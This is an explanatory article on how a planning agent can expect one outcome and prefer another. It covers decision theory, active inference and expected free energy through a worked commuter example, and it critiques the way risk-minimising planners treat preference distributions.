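# Preferred and expected states in planning: how an agent can expect one outcome and want another

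## What is the difference between expecting an outcome and preferring it?

Expecting an outcome means thinking it probable, while preferring it means ranking it above the alternatives. The two often go together, since people pursue what they want and sometimes get it, but neither implies the other. For example, a commuter on her way to a nine o'clock meeting is on a train that has been standing at a station for ten minutes. She can rationally think she will probably be late and still want to be on time. If the driver announced that the line was clear, she would think lateness less likely but want to be punctual just as much. If instead a colleague wrote to say that the meeting no longer mattered, her wish to be on time might fade while her estimated arrival time stayed the same.

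Any agent that plans needs both expectations and preferences. To evaluate a plan before acting on it, the agent has to work out what the plan would probably bring about, and it needs a standard for judging which results are better. Ordinary language makes expectations and preferences harder to distinguish because people use the word "expectation" for several different things.

### What "expectation" can mean

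Suppose the commuter can plan either to stay on the train or to walk out of the station and catch a bus. Some invented figures help distinguish the things she might mean by "I expect".

She may be talking about the present. A *state* is how things are, which may be hidden, and an *observation* is what the agent receives from it. She can see only that the train is not moving, not whether a signal has failed further up the line. From this observation, she puts the probability of a failed signal at 0.75. This is an estimate of the present state, and she cannot work out from it alone when she will arrive.

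She may instead be talking about what would happen under a particular plan. She thinks the probability of being late is 0.8 if she stays on the train and 0.6 if she takes the bus. "Forecast" is the safer word for such probabilities, which an agent assigns to future states or observations, usually assuming a particular plan.

A third possibility is an overall forecast that includes her own likely choice. She knows that on mornings like this she stays in her seat about half the time, so her overall probability of being late is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This is the figure to give a colleague who asks whether to start without her. It doesn't help her choose between the train and the bus, because it averages the two, and it will change as soon as she decides.

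Philosophers dispute whether an agent can properly have a forecast of this third kind while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she cannot. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out and criticises one of their arguments, which treats a probability as the odds at which someone would bet. If a friend offers the commuter a bet that she will catch the bus, she will consider what she stands to gain and how much she already wanted to catch it, and she can then win the bet by catching it. Her willingness to bet therefore does not measure her confidence. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects this and the other main arguments against such forecasts, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own choices. Some people certainly seem to have them. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*,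 discusses Professor Procrastinate, a stock character who has strong reason to write a review but predicts, knowing his own habits, that he will not write it.

Finally, an expectation in the mathematical sense is an average weighted by probability, so it need not be an outcome that anyone expects, or even one that could occur. Suppose the commuter will arrive either on time or exactly 30 minutes late. If she stays on the train, her expected lateness is 0.8 × 30 = 24 minutes, but she is certain she will not arrive 24 minutes late.

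A manager who tells the commuter "I expect you to be punctual" is making a demand, and could make it while being quite sure that the commuter will be late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a similar sentence, "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. The theories of planning that follow do not use "expect" in this normative sense.

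### Direction of fit

Philosophers often explain the difference between believing and wanting by *direction of fit*, which is whether a mismatch between a mental state and the world calls for changing the state or changing the world. The idea comes from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which Searle retold in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) when he proposed the name. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife that reads "beans, butter, bacon and bread", while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the man takes pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his record by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". Making the same change to the shopper's list would not correct his mistake, because the mistake is in what he bought. In Searle's terms, the detective's list has a word-to-world direction of fit, as statements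 do, and the shopper's list has a world-to-word direction of fit, as requests and promises do.

A forecast, like a wish, is about something that has not happened yet, but it has the same direction of fit as the detective's record. Suppose a second detective has watched the man for weeks and writes down in advance what he will buy. This list reads "beans, butter, bacon and bread", the same as the wife's shopping list, and both were written before anything was in the cart. If the man comes out with pork chops, the second detective has made a mistake and should think again about the man's habits. The wife's list is still not mistaken, because it is a list of what she wants him to buy.

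The same contrast applies to mental states. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, so when the commuter finds that she is wrong about the signal, she ought to change her mind. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit. When she finds that she will miss the start of the meeting, that does not make her wish to be there mistaken, and the wish gives her a reason to look for a bus.

Turning this picture into a definition is harder. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to define belief and desire by what each tends to do. On his account, a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring about what she wants. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot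 road and still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win but stops wanting this when the team starts to lose. The account could avoid the first counterexample by requiring that the driver believe what she seems to see, but it would then define belief in terms of belief.

This is a good objection to direction of fit as an analysis of what beliefs and desires are. It is a weaker objection to using the idea only to describe how each should respond to a mismatch with the world. Sobel and Copp agree that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms, but they deny that those norms can define the two states without circularity. A theory of planning often doesn't need such a definition, because it can use one quantity for how probable an outcome is and another for how good it is.

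### Why action seems to need both

According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, named after David Hume, beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum state the theory as three claims: explaining a goal-directed action requires both a belief and a desire, desires cannot be reduced to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. "Desire" here includes approval, liking, and the judgement that an action would be reasonable or dutiful, as well as urges and cravings. A commuter who dreads her meeting but thinks she ought to attend therefore still has a desire to attend in this sense.

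A passenger's belief that a bus is about to leave doesn't explain her behaviour unless she also wants to arrive on time. That wish, in turn, gives her no reason to choose the bus or the train unless she has some belief about them. Beliefs and wishes can also vary independently. The man in the next seat could have the same meeting, information and forecasts, but stay where he is because he would be delighted to miss the meeting. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Junker and colleagues quote, wrote that "any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief.

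*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) draws a similar distinction in psychology between belief-like states, which track what is probable, and desire-like states, which track what is valuable to the agent. On this account, neither kind of state has to be conscious. The paper cites studies of addiction in which people expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This example supports a separation between prediction and motivation, but a compulsion is not quite a preference, because someone may feel driven to take a drug and, on reflection, prefer not to take it.

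Opponents of the Humean theory hold that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. The issue also arises in *active inference*, a theory that treats perception, action and planning as approximate Bayesian inference. Its theorists disagree over whether an agent's preferences are a kind of belief.

### Probability and utility

Classical decision theory gives each side of the distinction its own number. The theory draws on work by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and reached its fullest form, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, in Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*. A probability function represents the agent's beliefs. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents the agent's desires, with higher numbers for outcomes that would satisfy them better. The agent then ranks its possible acts by *expected utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia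 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as follows:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an act, o is an outcome, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The sum is over all outcomes. "Expected" is used in its mathematical sense, meaning a probability-weighted average.

Suppose the commuter cares only about being on time, which has a utility of 10, while being late has a utility of 0. Staying on the train has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, and taking the bus has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. She should take the bus, but she should still expect to be late, because the probability of lateness on the bus is 0.6. For the man who hopes to miss the meeting, the utilities are reversed. The same forecasts give him an expected utility of 8 for the train and 6 for the bus, so he should stay on the train.

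The best choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so she should leave it. The first version also shows that an agent can choose well without expecting its favourite outcome, because the walker who takes the umbrella is certain that she will be dry but encumbered, which she ranks second.

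Utilities also differ from probabilities in that their zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the choice between acts. Probabilities cannot be rescaled or shifted in this way because they must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over a complete set of exclusive outcomes.

What it means in the formula to suppose that the agent does A remains contested. Richard Jeffrey used the ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability of the act and the outcome together divided by the probability of the act. Spohn and Levi object to this because it brings back the agent's forecast of her own choice. Savage's method starts from the probabilities of states outside the agent's control and considers what the act would lead to in each. The two methods can give different answers, as in Newcomb's problem,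 which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would refuse a further thousand in an open one. Refusing the thousand scores higher on Jeffrey's definition because refusal is good evidence that the million is there, while taking it scores higher on Savage's because the choice cannot alter what is already in the box. The two definitions normally agree in cases like the commuter's, where walking to the bus stop neither affects the signal nor provides any evidence about it.

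### Where forecasts come from

An agent can produce figures like the commuter's from a *generative model*, a probabilistic description of how states change with the agent's actions and how they give rise to observations. It is called generative because one can run it forwards to generate imaginary sequences of events, such as the signal failing, the train standing still and the passenger who stays on it arriving late. The result is a *probability distribution* over outcomes, which lists each possible outcome with its probability. For the plan of staying on the train, the probabilities are 0.2 for arriving on time and 0.8 for arriving late.

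*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising such probabilities when an observation arrives. The agent takes its earlier probability for each possible state, multiplies it by how probable that state made the observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that when the train first stopped, the commuter put the probability of a failed signal at 0.25. Her model gives a wait of at least ten minutes a probability of 0.9 if the signal has failed and 0.1 if it has not. After ten minutes she multiplies:

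| Possible state | Before the wait | Probability of the wait | Product | After the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal has failed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Signal is working | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

She forecasts whether she will be late from her estimate of the signal's state. If the signal has failed, staying on the train is certain to make her late; if it is working, the probability is 0.2. When the train first stopped, the probability of being late if she stayed was therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. After ten minutes it is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the bus offered a 0.4 chance of being on time throughout, staying on the train was the better plan at first, with a 0.6 chance, but is now the worse one, with a 0.2 chance. Her decision changed because her forecast changed, while her preferences stayed the same. Her preferences also had no effect on how she updated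 her estimate of the signal's state. The man beside her, who wants to be late, should also reach a 0.75 probability that the signal has failed if he started with the same model.

Expected utility is only one way to compare forecasts with preferences. Active inference scores a plan partly by how closely its forecast matches a distribution that gives high probability to wanted outcomes. Because this approach represents both forecasts and preferences as probabilities, it raises the question of whether an agent could merge the two and simply predict what it wants. Another question is what the commuter should do now that she is on her bus, having chosen the better plan but still expecting to be late. She may look for a third route, warn her colleagues, or reconsider how much the meeting matters, and a theory of planning should help explain which of these makes sense.

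## How does planning compare predicted futures with preferred ones?

To plan, an agent estimates the present state, forecasts the results of each plan, compares them with its preferences, acts, and starts again from what it then observes. Active inference scores each plan by how well its forecast results match those preferences and by how much the agent would learn from following it.

### One planning cycle

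Suppose on another morning no trains are running. The commuter is outside the station and could take the bus or walk to her nine o'clock meeting, but she doesn't know whether the bus is running.

She starts by estimating the present state. Before looking around, she put the probability that the bus was running at 0.6. She now sees a queue at the stop. In her model, the probability of a queue is 0.8 if the bus is running and 0.4 if it is not. Bayesian updating raises her estimate to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75.

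She then uses her model to predict the outcome of each plan. Waiting for the bus gives her a 0.8 chance of arriving on time if it is running and no chance if it isn't. Walking gives her a 0.3 chance either way.

| Plan | On time if the bus is running (0.75) | On time if it is not (0.25) | Forecast of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Walk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

As with the train, these figures do not depend on what she wants. She compares them with her preferences only after working them out. The bus scores better, so she joins the queue. If no bus comes in ten minutes, she treats that as a new observation and lowers her estimate of the probability that the bus is running. She then makes new forecasts from her current position and may decide to walk after all. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, in which the agent plans several steps ahead, takes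 only the first, and plans again.

### The active inference score

*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes this cycle for agents with a finite number of states, observations and actions. The literature labels the generative model's probability tables with letters. A gives the probability of each observation in each state, such as the 0.8 and 0.4 for the queue. B gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, such as the 0.8 chance that a running bus gets the commuter there on time. C is the preference distribution, which for the commuter might be, say, 0.9 for being on time and 0.1 for being late.

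The forecast under a plan is computed from the estimate of the present state, B and A. C is not used, although it assigns probabilities to the same outcomes. If the commuter came to care less about punctuality, and her C changed to 0.6 and 0.4, her forecast for the bus would still be 0.6 and 0.4, but the bus would get a better score. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, brings C into the scoring formula by replacing the probability of an observation given the plan with its probability given C.

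The score is the *expected free energy* of a plan, written G(π), where π is the plan. Lower is better. It is the sum of two terms:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ Q(o|π) × ln [Q(o|π) / C(o)]

ambiguity = Σ Q(s|π) × H[P(o|s)]

Q(o|π) is the forecast probability of observation o under the plan, and Q(s|π) is the forecast probability of state s. Risk is the KL divergence of the forecast from the preference distribution, which is zero only if the two are the same. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the state. The *entropy* H measures this uncertainty. It is zero when the state determines the observation and ln 2, or about 0.693, when the state leaves two equally probable observations. Both terms are in units called nats because they use the natural logarithm.

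The office clock will show the commuter for certain whether she is late, so ambiguity is zero for both plans and G is equal to risk:

Bus: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

Walk: 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.033

The agent then turns the scores into plan probabilities with a *softmax*, which makes each plan's probability proportional to e^−G. This gives e^−0.311 = 0.733 for the bus and e^−1.033 = 0.356 for walking. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67 for the bus and 0.33 for walking. Multiplying G by a constant greater than 1 before applying the softmax makes the agent favor the lower-scoring plan more strongly. With a constant of 4, the probability of the bus would be about 0.95.

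In Da Costa and colleagues' account, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action, then takes the action with the highest total. The commuter has only two plans, so she takes the more probable one, the bus. Longer problems can have too many plans to score. Four possible actions at each of ten steps make more than a million plans. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent can stop evaluating a plan once its score is much worse than the best found so far, but they accept that this is not enough for plans that reach far into the future.

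### Expecting 0.5 and preferring 0.9

The model can also average the forecasts over the plans. The commuter's overall probability of being on time is 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.50. The weights 0.67 and 0.33 are the probabilities that she will choose each plan, so the average includes a forecast of her own choice. Spohn and Levi think a deliberating agent cannot properly have such a forecast, but calculating one is routine in active inference.

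She therefore expects to be on time with a probability of 0.50 and has a preference of 0.9 for being on time. These numbers are consistent because C is the standard by which she scores her plans, not a second estimate of when she will arrive. Some gap would remain even if she were certain to choose the better plan, the bus, because her overall forecast would rise only to 0.6.

C affects this overall forecast through the plan probabilities. Suppose a man beside her wants to miss the meeting, so his C is 0.1 for being on time and 0.9 for being late. His forecasts for the two plans are the same as hers, but his risk is 0.751 for the bus and 0.154 for walking. He will walk with a probability of about 0.64, so his overall forecast of being on time is about 0.41. It is reasonable for C to affect the forecast, because what people want is evidence of what they will do.

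### Why look at the departure board?

Suppose a departure board round the corner shows whether the bus is running, and the commuter can look at it without losing any time. She doesn't care what the board shows for its own sake, so her C for this step gives "running" and "not running" 0.5 each. If she doesn't look, the model can represent her lack of information as an observation that is equally likely to be "running" or "not running", whether or not the bus is actually running.

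| First step | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the board | 0.131 | 0 | 0.131 |
| Don't look | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Looking scores better even though its risk is higher. The commuter thinks the board will show "running" with probability 0.75, which differs slightly from 0.5. But the state of the bus determines what the board shows, so there is no ambiguity.

The advantage of looking, 0.562 nats, is easier to understand if the same score is rearranged:

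G(π) = − information gain − expected log preference

*Information gain* is the KL divergence of the agent's updated estimate of the state from its earlier one, averaged over the observations it might receive. *Expected log preference* is the average of ln C(o) over those observations, and is higher when preferred observations are more likely. If the commuter looks, her estimate moves from 0.75 to either 1 or 0, and the average gain is 0.75 × ln(1/0.75) + 0.25 × ln(1/0.25) = 0.562. If she doesn't look, the gain is 0. The expected log preference is −0.693 in both cases, so G is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 for looking and 0.693 for not looking, as before.

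*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives a general proof that the two forms are equal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains where information gain appears in the first form. Information gain is the entropy of the forecast observations minus the ambiguity, and the risk term contains that entropy. An agent that minimized only risk would therefore account for only part of the information gain.

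The equality also depends on C being about observations. If the commuter's C were about whether the bus is running, not looking would score 0.824 instead of 0.693, while looking would still score 0.131. Da Costa and colleagues treat the difference between the two kinds of risk as approximately zero. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) treats the resulting scores as distinct because they penalize uncertainty differently.

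An observation can be informative without being useful. By the rearranged formula, the commuter's score for taking the bus is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311. The 0.673 is the information she will gain from the office clock about whether she is late, when she can no longer do anything about it. The board is useful because she can see it before she chooses, but whether the planner counts that benefit depends on what kind of plan it can evaluate.

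If a plan is a fixed sequence of actions, "look, then take the bus" still gives her a 0.6 chance of being on time, because she goes to the bus stop even when the board shows that the bus isn't running. If later actions can depend on what the board shows, she can consider "look, then take the bus if it is running and walk if it is not", which raises her chance of being on time to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675.

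*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) calls planning with fixed sequences *open-loop* and planning with conditional responses *closed-loop*. Standard expected free energy is open-loop. A commuter who used it would probably still look at the board for the information gain, and could then replan and walk if necessary. But she would not have counted the value of being able to replan when deciding whether to look, so if looking took a few minutes, she might wrongly decide that it wasn't worth the time. One remedy is a recursive score like the one in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026). It adds each action's risk and ambiguity to the expected score of the actions after it, given what the agent would believe by then.

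Nuijten and de Vries tested the difference in a simulated maze. The reward was at one of two places on a ring of five, and a cue showed which. Visiting the cue took a step and then sent the agent to a random place on the ring, so no fixed sequence of moves could reliably use the cue. The agent scored 1 for reaching the right place, −1 for the wrong one, and 0.33 for a safe alternative. Each method had 100 attempts.

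| Method | Values information | Later actions can depend on what happens | Visited the cue | Reached the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference with joint inference of states and actions | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Sophisticated Inference, which searches a tree of possible observations | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| The joint method without the information terms | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
| The joint method with actions made independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
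| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |

The fourth method always went to the cue but almost never used it well, because its plans could not make later actions depend on what it found there.

The third row is weaker evidence that a planner needs a separate reward for information. Judged on punctuality alone, the commuter's conditional plan is better than taking the bus without looking first, so a planner that cared only about punctuality would have a reason to look. In the experiment, the formula let planned actions depend on the reward's location even if the agent had not visited the cue. This probably explains why a method without the information terms assigned no benefit to visiting it.

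The percentages also vary with the set-up. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, used nearly the same maze, with a slightly larger penalty for visiting the cue, and found that an agent using standard expected free energy reached the reward in 61% of attempts. In a simpler T-shaped maze, where the result of every move was certain, it succeeded every time, as did agents using Sophisticated Inference and the researchers' own method. Agents using two methods without information terms never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. In a third task, which involved finding a key and opening a door, the success rate was 89% with or without the information terms. The agent came across what it needed to know while moving around, and there was no separate cue to visit.

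### Where does the score come from?

Active inference claims more for expected free energy than that it works well. Its theorists usually present the score as a consequence of the principle that governs perception, which is to minimise *variational free energy*:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

Here E is an average over the agent's estimate Q(s), and P(o, s) is the probability its model gives to the state and the observation together. F is lowest when Q is the estimate that Bayesian updating would give. When the commuter sees the queue, F is 0.590 if Q gives a probability of 0.5 that the bus is running, and reaches its minimum of 0.446 at the correct probability of 0.75. An agent can therefore approximate Bayesian updating by adjusting its estimate until F stops falling.

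Calculating F requires an actual observation, which a planner doesn't have yet. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes the usual solution, averaging the free energy under a plan over the observations the agent predicts. The argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to choose plans that will minimise it in future.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that this does not lead to the standard score. Carrying free energy over into the future gives what they call the Free Energy of the Future, or FEF. They compare it with G, where P̃ is the generative model with the agent's preferences built in and both averages are over the states and observations forecast under the plan:

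FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

FEF uses the estimate of the state that the agent makes after the observation, as ordinary free energy does, while G uses the estimate from before it. The average difference between the two is the information gain, so G equals FEF minus information gain. On this view, the drive to explore comes from subtracting information gain in the definition of G, not from minimising free energy.

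For the departure board, FEF is 0.693 whether or not the commuter looks, so it gives her no reason to look. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that FEF discourages exploration, but that depends on how the preferences enter P̃. They factor P̃ so that information gain appears as a penalty. If P̃ is instead made from the commuter's C and her updated estimate of the state, as in the standard score, the information gain cancels out.

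Millidge and colleagues propose instead that an agent should minimise the KL divergence between two complete models, a "veridical" one of what will happen and a "biased" one of what it wants to happen. This explicitly separates forecasts from preferences, and explains how an agent can pursue its goals without distorting its picture of the world. The formula also contains an information gain term, and they expect it to produce the same exploration as G, but it doesn't in the board example. Their score has no ambiguity term, so it equals the risk, which is 0.131 for looking and 0 for not looking, and the commuter would walk past the board.

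Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, agrees that the standard score is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and identifies two approximations behind the usual derivation. One is that the agent's estimate of the state is the same before and after an observation. The other is that its model can be divided into the updated estimate and the probability of the observation. Together they imply that observations carry no information about states, which is an awkward assumption for deriving the value of information. Kenny proposes that the agent minimise the divergence of its predictions from its model, using the same method for perception and action.

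Some theorists start from physics instead. Da Costa and colleagues argue that any system that persists over time and has a boundary separating it from its surroundings is most likely to take the courses of action that minimise expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) similarly uses expected free energy to specify a system's most likely path. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't remove the need for a justification, because the physical quantity it starts from needs one too.

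The 2025 paper by de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues and the 2026 paper by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, which have the same title, offer a different answer. They start with an ordinary variational free energy and add factors to the generative model. One is a preference distribution over future states. The others are three *epistemic priors*, which make some possibilities more probable because of their effect on the agent's uncertainty. The first favours plans that leave more future states open. The second favours states in which the agent can predict its observations well, and the third favours observations that would teach it about fixed features of its world, such as how often buses fail to run. With these additions, the free energy becomes:

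F = average G over plans + complexity

*Complexity* is the KL divergence of the agent's inferred distribution from the generative model without the additions. Minimising F again gives plan probabilities through a softmax, but with complexity and any prior cost of the plan added to G.

This shows that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimising a single quantity of the same kind that it minimises in perception. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) bases an approach to robotics on this, but without benchmark comparisons. The result does not show that an agent that minimises free energy must value information, because De Vries, Nuijten and their colleagues chose the epistemic priors so that G would result, much as Millidge and colleagues had obtained G by subtracting the information gain from FEF. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the distribution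 the agent is still inferring, whereas a prior is normally set before inference.

The derivation also makes it harder to keep forecasts separate from preferences. In the commuter's calculation, the agent used A and B to set the forecast for the bus at 0.6 before it applied C. In the new formula, the agent infers its distribution over future states from a model that already contains its preferences. The complexity term penalises departures from what A and B imply but does not prevent them, and an agent whose forecasts are biased towards its goals may choose badly.

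## What does it mean to prefer a probability distribution over outcomes?

There are two ways to read a preference distribution such as the commuter's C, which gives 0.9 to being on time and 0.1 to being late. The probabilities may represent how strongly she prefers one outcome to the other, or they may describe a mix of outcomes that she wants, in which she is late one time in ten. Few people want such a mix, but a planner that tries to match its forecast to C treats C as a mix. It can therefore reject a plan that is certain to bring about the best outcome.

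### Turning utilities into probabilities

In the earlier example, being on time had a utility of 10 and being late a utility of 0. The usual way to turn such numbers into a preference distribution is to multiply each utility by a constant β, raise e to that power, and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

C(o) = e^(β × U(o)) / Σ e^(β × U(o′))

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to turn rewards into preferences. The *inverse temperature* β is a positive constant that determines how strongly C is weighted towards the better outcomes. C is nearly flat when β is low (a high temperature) and becomes concentrated on the best outcome as β increases.

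| β | C for being on time | C for being late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The conversion also works in reverse, because the logarithm of C(o) is β × U(o) minus a constant. A log preference is therefore a utility on a different scale, and expected log preference ranks plans in the same order as expected utility.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are both arbitrary, but only the unit affects C. Adding 5 to both of the commuter's utilities leaves C unchanged, whereas doubling them has the same effect on C as doubling β. Her utilities therefore determine C only once someone chooses β, and expected utility theory gives no reason to choose one value of β over another.

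No finite utility produces a probability of exactly zero. If a designer sets C to 1 for being on time and 0 for being late, every plan with any chance of lateness has infinite risk. The bus and the walk from the earlier example would then both have infinite risk, although the bus is twice as likely to get the commuter there on time.

### The taxi and the train

Suppose the trains are running again, and the commuter can also take a taxi at no extra cost. The taxi is always on time and the train is on time 90% of the time. She cares only about punctuality, so the taxi has an expected utility of 10 and the train 9. With C at 0.9 and 0.1, their risks are:

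Taxi: 1 × ln(1/0.9) = 0.105

Train: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

An agent that minimises risk therefore takes the train. Any train that is on time more than about 74% of the time has a lower risk than the taxi, even if it doesn't match C exactly.

The definition of KL divergence explains why. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives two terms:

risk = Σ Q(o) × ln [Q(o) / C(o)] = − Σ Q(o) × ln C(o) − [− Σ Q(o) × ln Q(o)]

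The first term is the negative of the expected log preference, called the *cross-entropy* of the forecast and C. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the forecast, so risk is cross-entropy minus entropy.

| Plan | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Train | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Judged by cross-entropy alone, the taxi wins by 0.105 to 0.325, in agreement with expected utility. The train wins on risk because its outcome is uncertain and the formula subtracts that uncertainty. In units of utility, minimising risk is the same as maximising

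expected utility + entropy / β

With β at 0.22, the train scores 9 + 1.48 = 10.48 and the taxi 10. A larger β shrinks the bonus for uncertainty, so at 0.69, where C is 0.999 and 0.001, the train scores only 9.47. The taxi now has both a lower risk (0.001 against 0.367) and a lower cross-entropy (0.001 against 0.692). The problem is smaller but remains, since a train that was on time 99.9% of the time would have zero risk and still beat the taxi.

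Multiplying the whole score by a constant before the softmax, as active inference models often do, does not help, because it also enlarges the entropy term. With C at 0.9 and 0.1, the softmax gives the train a probability of 0.53. A constant of 4 would raise this to 0.60.

The bonus also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose the model lists "late because of a signal" and "late because of a missing driver" separately, each with a utility of 0 because the commuter does not care why she is late. If the train's 10% chance of lateness splits evenly between them, the expected utilities are still 10 and 9. But C becomes 0.818 for being on time and 0.091 for each kind of lateness, and the train's advantage in risk grows from 0.105 to 0.175.

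### Is the entropy bonus ever reasonable?

Da Costa and colleagues describe the entropy term as keeping options open, and cite evidence that people do this and that they explore as well as seek reward. A plan that leaves several destinations within reach can be valuable if the agent will be able to choose among them later. The commuter's uncertainty about the train gives her no such choice, because she cannot decide to be on time once the signal has failed. The entropy term is the same for both if their forecasts are equally uncertain, whether or not the agent can choose the outcome.

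The bonus can also be interpreted as curiosity. If the office clock will show for certain whether she is late, the information gain from taking the train is 0.325, which equals the entropy of the forecast. She would learn nothing by taking the taxi, since she already knows she would be on time. The information from the train is the same kind of useless information that appeared in the score for the bus.

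Da Costa and colleagues associate minimising risk with the risk-averse decisions that behavioural economists study. In the taxi example, minimising risk has the opposite effect, because the agent turns down a guaranteed good outcome for an uncertain one.

Matching makes more sense when the agent wants a mix. A teacher who wants to question each of ten pupils equally often has a target distribution that gives each pupil a probability of 0.1, and drawing names at random would serve her well. Something similar may be true of living things, which have to keep quantities such as body temperature within a range. Da Costa and colleagues describe active inference as the agent acting to keep itself distributed over states according to C. The difficulty comes from using the same formula for the teacher's aim and the commuter's.

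### Target distributions in control theory

Control theorists have also used probability distributions to express goals. In *fully probabilistic design*, the designer specifies an "ideal" distribution that gives high probability to the desired joint behaviour of the controller and the part of the world it influences. The controller then makes the actual distribution as close to the ideal as it can. This approach is attractive partly because there are general rules for combining and dividing probabilities, but not for loss functions, which measure how bad outcomes are. Miroslav Kárný and Tomáš Kroupa gave the method an axiomatic basis in 2012. The method includes ordinary Bayesian decision-making as a special case.

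*KL control*, which Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen and others developed, usually builds the target by taking the probability each outcome would have if the agent did not intervene and multiplying it by a weight that is larger for better outcomes. Suppose the commuter would have a 0.2 chance of being on time if she stayed on a stalled train. The utilities and β that gave a C of 0.9 and 0.1 make the weight for being on time nine times the weight for being late. Multiplying 0.2 by 9 and 0.8 by 1 gives 1.8 and 0.8, which become 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling.

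An agent that matches this target trades utility against a penalty for departing from what would have happened anyway. In a machine, that penalty may stand for effort or fuel. The target is therefore partly a forecast, and no one could tell from the figure of 0.69 alone how much of it comes from what the commuter wants and how much from what trains usually do. The simpler formula for C corresponds to starting from equal probabilities for all outcomes.

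### When does matching maximise reward?

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. The numbers of states, actions and time steps must be finite. The agent must know the reward for each state and the probability of each result of each action. If states are hidden, it must also estimate them exactly. C must be calculated from the rewards using the formula above, with β increasing without limit.

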